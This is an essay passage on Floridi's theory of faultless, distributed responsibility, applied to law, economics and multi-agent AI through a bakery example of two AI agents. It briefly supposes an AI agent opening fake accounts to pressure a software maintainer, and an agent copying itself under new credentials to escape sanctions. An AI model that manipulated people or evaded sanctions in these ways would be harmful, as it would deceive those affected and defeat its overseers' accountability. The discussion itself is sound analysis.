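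The other case concerned the river Merwede, where up to three boats could moor side by side outside the harbours. A fourth boat tied up next to three others. In 1931 the court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to remedy the situation.

The cases have nearly the same causal structure. Each pair of cyclists and each row of three boats was permissible on its own, and the breach occurred only when they were combined. On Floridi's own account, the rulings differ because of how easily each party could have ended the breach. That is a question of control, which is an ordinary condition of responsibility, so a philosopher could reach both verdicts without the concept of distributed morality.

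The boats are also hard to reconcile with Floridi's first statement of the exemption, that an agent may escape responsibility by showing it had no involvement in the interactions that led to *C*. The three moored boats were involved, but the court excused them. Floridi later allows responsibility to vary with an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. One of the three boats might have been easy to move, for example, or the two original cyclists might have been chained together and on their way to a locksmith. This makes the theory more humane, but it also makes lack of control a ground for exemption again.

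The rulings also do not cover the hardest cases, in which no one person can end the harm by stopping. Any one of the three cyclists could end the breach by dropping back, but if one parent switches off their engine, thirty-nine others are still running.

Dutch civil law has another rule that resembles assigning full responsibility to each agent. *Leidt de fout van een groepsgenoot tot eigen schuld van de benadeelde?* (van Emden and Gijsbers, 2024) discusses a group of runners who set out exercises across the full width of a road just as a cyclist comes along. Under article 6:102 of the Civil Code, an injured person can claim the full damage from any one of the people liable for it. But the rule applies only to people who are already liable on other grounds, and the injured person recovers the damage only once.

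### Is it fair?

The obvious objection is that people should not have to answer for harm they neither intended nor could have prevented. Floridi calls this reasonable and gives two replies. One is that some cases are tragic, and the unfairness is real. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's idea of outcome responsibility, which holds that a person who intervenes in the world is responsible for the result even if it was bad luck.

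The appeal to outcome responsibility supports less than Floridi needs. If a careful lorry driver hits a child who runs into the road, most of us expect the driver to feel worse than a bystander would, and perhaps to write to the family. We do not think the driver deserves full blame. Outcome responsibility may explain why the driver's connection to the accident matters, but it does not show that the connection should count for as much as guilt.

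His other reply, which I think is stronger, is that in cases that are not tragic, people know the rule in advance, as Dutch cyclists do.

Once notified, each parent can qualify for exemption by switching off, which takes her out of the network that causes the attack, even though it cannot prevent the attack. Floridi has in effect replaced control over the outcome with control over one's own part in it, which is much easier to have.

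The fairness of faultless responsibility depends on how hard it is for people to leave. Floridi concedes in a footnote that a successful executive can challenge an immoral policy, or resign over it, more easily than a young employee can. Similarly, a parent running a car heater for a baby in January would find it harder to stop than a parent alone in the car in June. Holding them equally responsible burdens them unequally unless someone considers their circumstances, which Floridi agrees is necessary.

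Floridi adds that the purpose is to prevent evil and foster good, not to blame or punish agents for actions that turned out badly. This fits poorly with his statement elsewhere in the paper that his topic is praise and blame for what someone has already done, rather than an obligation to see that something happens. If prevention is the aim, one could tell the forty parents that they share a duty to clean the air without claiming that each is fully to blame for the attack. Floridi could reply that people take such a duty more seriously when they will have to answer for the result.

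Floridi answers the objection that the scheme is unrealistic by saying that we already use a crude version of it. We blame chief executives, generals and prime ministers for mistakes by people under them, even when they knew nothing about them. He would spread this responsibility across all the relevant members of a network. But leaders accept their positions knowing that this comes with the job, and they have authority over the people whose mistakes they answer for. Most members of a network don't have that authority or a leader's salary.

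### Caution and group penalties

Floridi gives more weight to the danger that his mechanism will make people too cautious. Prudent cyclists might stop riding in pairs, and a reckless third cyclist could force a careful rider to drop back. In the tragedy of the commons, nobody would graze even one cow if doing so made them fully responsible for ruining the pasture. He suggests that society could still hold reckless individuals responsible for their own excessive risks, and that the two cyclists might complain to the third who got them fined. Incentives could encourage people to take reasonable risks, much as insurance does in business.

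The problem is easier to see if we treat responsibility as a charge. Suppose each of five agents can take a precaution that costs 3 and prevents 10 of joint harm. Suppose, separately, that each gains 15 from an activity that does 20 of unavoidable harm in total.

| | Each pays for all the harm | Each pays a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the precaution | Saves 10 for a cost of 3, so the agent takes it | Saves 2 for a cost of 3, so the agent does not |
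| Joining the activity | 15 − 20 = −5, so the agent leaves | 15 − 4 = 11, so the agent stays |

Full charges produce the right amount of care, unlike equal shares, but they also drive all five agents out of an activity worth 5 × 15 − 20 = 55 to society.

Economists call the first half of this the problem of moral hazard in teams. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, considers a team in which only the total output *x* can be observed, so pay can depend only on *x*. If the members divide exactly what they produce, their payments *s*ᵢ(*x*) must add up to *x*. Each member bears the whole burden of her own effort but must share the extra output with the others, so she has too little reason to work. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concluded that controlling these incentives takes a scheme that does not balance the budget, with someone to administer it. Charging each agent for the full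 harm does not balance the budget either. If five agents each pay 10 for the same 10 of harm, they pay 50 altogether, and the extra 40 has to go somewhere else.

*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen 1987) shows that Holmstrom's result holds for agents who are indifferent to risk, but not always for those who dislike it. It also examines a "massacre" contract, which punishes all the agents but one when the team does badly. This contract can produce the best level of effort in a wider range of cases than any other budget-balancing contract. A group penalty can evidently work well even if it has little to do with what any member did.

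Pollution from many scattered sources raises the same difficulty, since a regulator may be able to measure a lake's pollution but not the runoff from each farm. Economists including Kathleen Segerson have proposed ambient taxes, which charge every polluter according to the total pollution. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, tested a linear and a nonlinear version in the laboratory. When participants could not communicate, both taxes brought emissions close to the social optimum. This is decent evidence that people respond to a charge for a joint result even when nobody can observe what each person contributed.

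It is weaker evidence for Floridi's mechanism, because he expects the agents to put pressure on one another, and agents who can coordinate have a reason to spend too much on prevention. Together the five pay 50 for every 10 of harm, so as a group they would gain by spending 40 to prevent it, which wastes 30.

A threshold can reduce the loss of useful activity. Suppose the regulator charges each of the five agents only for harm above the unavoidable 20. If all take the precaution, nobody pays a charge and each gains 15 − 3 = 12. If one skips it, the harm rises to 30 and everyone pays 10. The careless agent then ends up with 5, which is less than the 12 it would have had by taking the precaution but more than the 2 left to each careful agent. In the experiment by Suter and colleagues, changing the threshold did not change average emissions, but it increased the inefficiency that came from differences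 between individual decisions.

Differences between the agents also matter. Earlier theory suggested that ambient taxes should work equally well whatever the size of the firms, but the laboratory experiments in *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* showed that the distribution of sizes significantly affects what groups decide, in both desirable and undesirable ways. A network that joins a large company to thousands of individual users is far more uneven than a group of forty parents, so an equal default is riskier in such a network.

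Floridi hopes that a publicly known rule will prevent harm before anyone has to apply it. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a similar arrangement, in which a regulator holds an ambient tax in reserve while polluters act voluntarily. The threat of the tax can lead polluters to cut pollution at the lowest cost, but whether that is the only stable outcome depends on how the regulator designs the tax and whether it can apply the tax retroactively. It may therefore not be enough for everyone to know that a penalty exists, because the agents' behaviour also depends on the penalty's terms.

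## Responsibility gaps in multi-agent AI systems

Floridi tested the idea of faultless responsibility using examples of cyclists and boats. He and his colleagues at the Digital Ethics Lab soon applied a modified version to AI.

### What the lab took from the theory

In *Science*, Taddeo and Floridi (2018) write that the effects of acting on an AI system's output often come from countless interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware, which they call distributed agency. They repeat the 2016 paper's criticism that an ethics based on individual intentions cannot deal with this, and adopt its central idea that an agent can be responsible for a result it did not intend.

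Taddeo and Floridi also alter Floridi's earlier account. Software and hardware help to produce the effects, but when Taddeo and Floridi distribute responsibility, they mention only designers, regulators and users. Because they leave out the programs and add regulators, a government office that approved a diagnostic system could be fully responsible for a tumour the system missed. They also separate responsibility from the ability to control the outcome, whereas Floridi had let it vary with an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. Their article is short and gives no reasons for these changes, so it may be a mistake to read a new theory into them.

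*The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, updates a survey the lab published in 2016, which listed traceability among six ethical concerns about algorithms. Because many parties design, build and run an algorithm, it can be hard to find the cause of a harm and therefore hard to tell who is responsible. Tsamados and colleagues present Floridi's mechanism as a response to this problem. On their reading, it separates responsibility entirely from punishment and reward and is meant to correct mistakes. That reading gives up much of the deterrence Floridi was counting on, since a responsible agent is still open to blame in Floridi's 2016 paper.

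In February 2017 the European Parliament voted for a resolution under which advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. In *Robots, Jobs, Taxes, and Responsibilities*, Floridi (2017) said this was probably a mistake. He asked who is responsible if a robot breaks a neighbour's window: the manufacturer, the shop, the owner or the robot itself. Even for very capable robots, he would adapt the Roman rule that the owner of an enslaved person was responsible for any damage that person caused. In his view, giving robots legal personality would relieve the people who ought to control them of their responsibility.

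The Roman rule makes one owner liable, whereas Floridi's 2016 mechanism would make everyone who helped cause the window to break fully responsible. The two are compatible because Floridi treats moral responsibility as independent of legal liability, but the Roman rule is more useful to a neighbour who wants the window repaired.

### A bakery's wages

Suppose a bakery has £10,000 in the bank and owes its staff £3,000 on Friday. The owner uses an accounting service with two AI agents, one that buys supplies and one that moves spare cash into savings. On Wednesday the buying agent finds a discount on flour and spends £4,000, which is within its limit. The savings agent, also within its limit, puts £4,500 into a thirty-day account. Either payment alone would have left enough for the wages (£6,000 or £5,500). Together they leave £1,500, so the bakery does not pay the wages and one employee misses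 her rent.

Five parties contributed to this without breaking any rules: the two agents, the bakery's owner, the firm that runs the service, and the developer of the model behind both agents.

Floridi's first step is to identify the bad outcome, which here is that the staff weren't paid. The second is to find the network that caused it, and the third is to hold each of the five fully responsible by default. The fourth is to put things right. The firm might make both agents check a shared list of pending payments, the owner might set a minimum balance before payday, and the developer might test how several copies of its model behave when they draw on one account. If the staff aren't paid again next month, the parties repeat the steps.

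Without the third step, the developer could say that its model did what the firm asked, the firm could say that the owner accepted the limits, and the owner could say that she trusted the software. These statements would all be true, but under Floridi's default none of them is an excuse, and each party has a reason to make its own repair without waiting for the others.

The default is less clearly fair to the developer, which may supply the same model to a thousand firms and cannot see any bakery's bank account. The developer was involved, but it can argue that the firm was far better placed to prevent the clash, and that its own share of responsibility should be smaller if responsibility varies with the ability to avoid the outcome.

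I also doubt that the case stays faultless for long. Perhaps nobody could reasonably have expected the first clash, although a strict critic would say that letting two agents spend from one account is an obvious hazard. Once the parties have been through the five steps, they all know about the danger, and a firm that lets the clash happen again is negligent. The mechanism therefore applies mainly to new kinds of harm.

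### Acts that are already wrong

Many of the harms that people fear from AI agents, unlike the bakery's, involve an act that is wrong in itself. Suppose an agent tasked with getting its code into a software project opens several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. That act is wrong whatever other agents do, so the outcome is not a distributed moral action as Floridi defines it, where each contributing act is morally neutral.

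Floridi judges acts by their effect on whoever receives them, so even a program without a mind can do wrong, and this one left the maintainer worse off. The developer who trained the agent and the user who gave it the task may have done nothing objectionable, which puts them in much the same position as the maker of Matthias's lift. Floridi could extend his default to them, but he built it for networks in which no single act is wrong.

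Tsamados and colleagues report a real case that is more mixed. ProPublica journalists found that Facebook's advertising system contained a user category with an antisemitic name and more than 2,200 members. They placed an advertisement targeting such categories, and Facebook approved it with minor changes. The company later said that algorithms had created the categories from users' responses, and that it had never intended or anticipated this use.

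Facebook's algorithm played a fairly neutral part, since it only gathered what people had typed. But some of those people had typed something hateful, and the company had approved an advertisement aimed at them. An inquiry can find fault in those acts without a new theory of responsibility. Tsamados and colleagues treat the company's explanation as an example of agency laundering, which means distancing oneself from a suspect act by blaming the algorithm. Faultless responsibility would remove that excuse, but by default it would also treat Facebook the same as every other contributor, which seems too lenient.

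### What a program can answer for

Taddeo and Floridi did not assign responsibility to programs, but in his 2016 paper Floridi says that some artificial agents are autonomous, interactive and adaptable enough to bear it. If the bakery's two agents meet that standard, each is fully responsible for the unpaid wages and open to blame, although Floridi and Sanders had earlier thought it ridiculous to blame a program.

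The simplest way to reconcile the two papers is to limit a program's share of responsibility to repair or removal. This leaves no blame unassigned, because the owner, the firm and the developer are each already fully responsible, rather than dividing a fixed total with the programs. Calling the programs responsible then only marks them as things to fix, without changing anyone's blame.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that sanctions on AI agents can deter other agents and satisfy people's wish for justice, as well as remove or reform the agent that did the harm. Like Floridi, they compare allocating blame to correcting errors in machine learning, but they call for an accurate account of what each part of the system contributed, whereas Floridi starts from equal shares of responsibility.

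Repair can also be difficult. An agent may combine a base model from one company with further training by another and data from a third, so whoever repairs it has to know which part to change. An agent under sanction might copy itself and return with new credentials, much as the directors of a failed company start a new company to escape the old one's debts.

Floridi's appeal to common knowledge raises a related problem, because one may doubt that a program knows anything. The problem is smaller in formal logic, where knowledge can be defined without requiring a mind. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, represent an agent's ignorance by listing the situations it cannot tell apart. In one of their examples, Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob has to pick. One choice would get him the result he wants, but he does not know which, because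 the two arrangements look the same to him. In this limited sense, the bakery's buying agent could know about the savings transfer if its inputs differed depending on whether the transfer had taken place.

Floridi hopes that social pressure will produce restraint. Announcing a rule may be enough for people, since a cyclist who knows about the fine wants to avoid it. But with programs, somebody has to build in the restraint. A buying agent could have the rule in its instructions and still order the flour, unless its developer had trained it to give the rule some weight.

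### Finding the network

None of this helps if nobody can tell which agents were involved, which Floridi concedes may happen. The bakery's bank statement shows two payments, but not why both agents acted on Wednesday. Perhaps the firm had updated the model on Tuesday, or a supplier's email had prompted the order. Tsamados and colleagues give several reasons why such questions may have no answer. Developers can reprogram an algorithm continually, which may blur its history, and a learning algorithm changes its own rules. Once personal data is on the data brokers' market, its source is often impossible to trace, partly because of trade secrets and partly because brokers mix genuine data with computer-generated information.

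Floridi's exemption does not help with this, because it requires an agent to show that it was not involved, and that requirement can apply only to agents that somebody has already found.

Full responsibility has an advantage over proportional shares when the network can't be fully traced. If the accounting firm has vanished, the owner is still fully responsible, whereas no one's proportional share can be set until the whole network is known. The drawback is that the party who is easiest to find, often the user, may have to answer alone.

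It is better to keep records before anything goes wrong. Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to register, and having the companies that supply base models check the agents' credentials and produce audit trails. These suppliers are few and easy to identify because training such models is expensive. The scheme would work less well for models that anyone can download and run privately.

### Who could have prevented it?

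Naumov and Tao keep the requirement of control that Floridi weakens. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did.

Naumov and Tao's main example is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are twelve feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both. If the missiles go, all three people are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. Suppose instead that an enemy attacks and the President decides against retaliating. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, since either officer might have refused to turn a key, and neither officer could have guaranteed one alone. If people are responsible only for what they could have prevented, nobody is responsible for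 the failure to retaliate. That sounds wrong, and Naumov and Tao note that the President is still responsible in another sense, for seeing to it that no strike took place.

In the bakery, each agent could have saved the wages by holding back its own payment, so both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, consider a procedure defective if it can leave more than one party responsible. They think this leads people to blame one another in a circle, or to stand by and leave the problem to someone else. Floridi expects the opposite, because the more people will have to answer for a harm, the more likely one of them is to urge caution. Both are claims about behaviour, and which is right may differ between three cyclists who can shout at one another and a chain of companies with lawyers. Jiang and Naumov add that,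 for now, owners and manufacturers should probably answer for what artificial agents do, so in the bakery case responsibility would fall on people.

Under this definition, no one is responsible at the school gate, because no parent alone could have prevented the asthma attack. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, offer a way to narrow this gap. Suppose 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and two factories have 20 kg each. Factory A decides first, and factory B sees what it does. If A dumps its waste, B can no longer save the fish. A could not have guaranteed their survival either, because B might have dumped its own waste. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths. A is therefore responsible for the fact that no one is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

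They prove that when *n* agents act once each in a fixed sequence, at least one of them is always responsible at some order up to *n*. This result fits a chain of AI agents that pass work along better than it fits forty parents who come and go freely.

Naumov and Tao prove that, without these higher orders, a procedure in which everyone can see what has happened so far has no gap if and only if every possible course of events includes a point at which one agent can secure either result. They call this an elected dictatorship. For example, a dean may either decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes in secret. No committee member can settle the matter alone, so none of them is responsible. The dean is always responsible, because the dean could have decided.

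Someone who gives a group of AI agents a task she could have done herself is in a similar position. This seems to me a better reason to hold the bakery's owner responsible than the mere fact that she helped cause the loss. But the two-key rule is meant to prevent any one person from launching missiles. A designer may have to choose between a procedure that nobody can abuse alone and one that always leaves somebody responsible for the result.

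Checking a procedure for gaps is also hard, even with a complete description of it. One has to go through every combination of actions that ends badly, ask whether some agent had an alternative, and test that alternative against everything the later agents might do. Thirty agents with two options each have 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion. Jiang and Naumov show that the problem is Π₃-complete, so computer scientists do not expect an efficient general method for solving it.

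### Making the program the defendant

Leibo and colleagues are most concerned with harms for which no owner can be found. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then causes harm, Floridi's network may contain nobody who can answer for that harm.

Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model for sanctioning AI agents. When a ship does great damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim, and nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious. In the same way, a court might seize an AI agent's funds or halt its software. Leibo and colleagues regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

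Floridi's objection to electronic persons applies here, and both sides appeal to Roman law. Leibo and colleagues point to the *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave an enslaved person to trade with, which capped the owner's liability at the value of the fund. They suggest a digital version, in which an agent must have registered capital or insurance. Floridi had reason to fear such a cap, because a firm could put £1,000 behind its agent and owe nothing more if the agent caused a £50,000 loss. Leibo and colleagues can fairly reply that owners may escape liability anyway, by arguing that they did not control or foresee what the agent did. But a rule for ownerless agents also gives people a reason to make their agents look ownerless. Much would depend on whether the required capital or insurance was large enough to cover the likely losses.

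One version of their scheme comes close to Floridi's. The agent that directly caused the harm faces the heaviest sanction, its supervisors may face lighter ones, and its peers may go on probation if they failed to monitor it. Responsibility still spreads through the network, but each agent's share depends on what it was supposed to do, which seems fairer than dividing responsibility equally.

### Liability without blame

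The law can settle who pays without deciding who is morally responsible. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so strict liability for defects covers it. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, as in Dutch civil law. But there may be no defect if both of the bakery's agents worked as they should, and the directive does not cover purely financial losses such as late wages.

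Criminal law also has a responsibility gap. Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, use the term "hard AI crime" for harmful acts by AI systems that no human planned or could have foreseen. No human then has the guilty mind that the offence requires. Floridi's theory is of little use in these cases because he denies that its purpose is to punish.

How much it matters that nobody is to blame depends on what the people harmed want. The bakery's staff want their wages and some assurance that they will be paid on time next month. Insurance and a change to the software would give them both. If an AI system had killed someone, the family would probably want more, and Leibo and colleagues mention the argument that punishing a machine could satisfy a human need for justice. But deleting a program, or holding a developer responsible only by default, will do little for a family that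 wants someone to admit a wrong.
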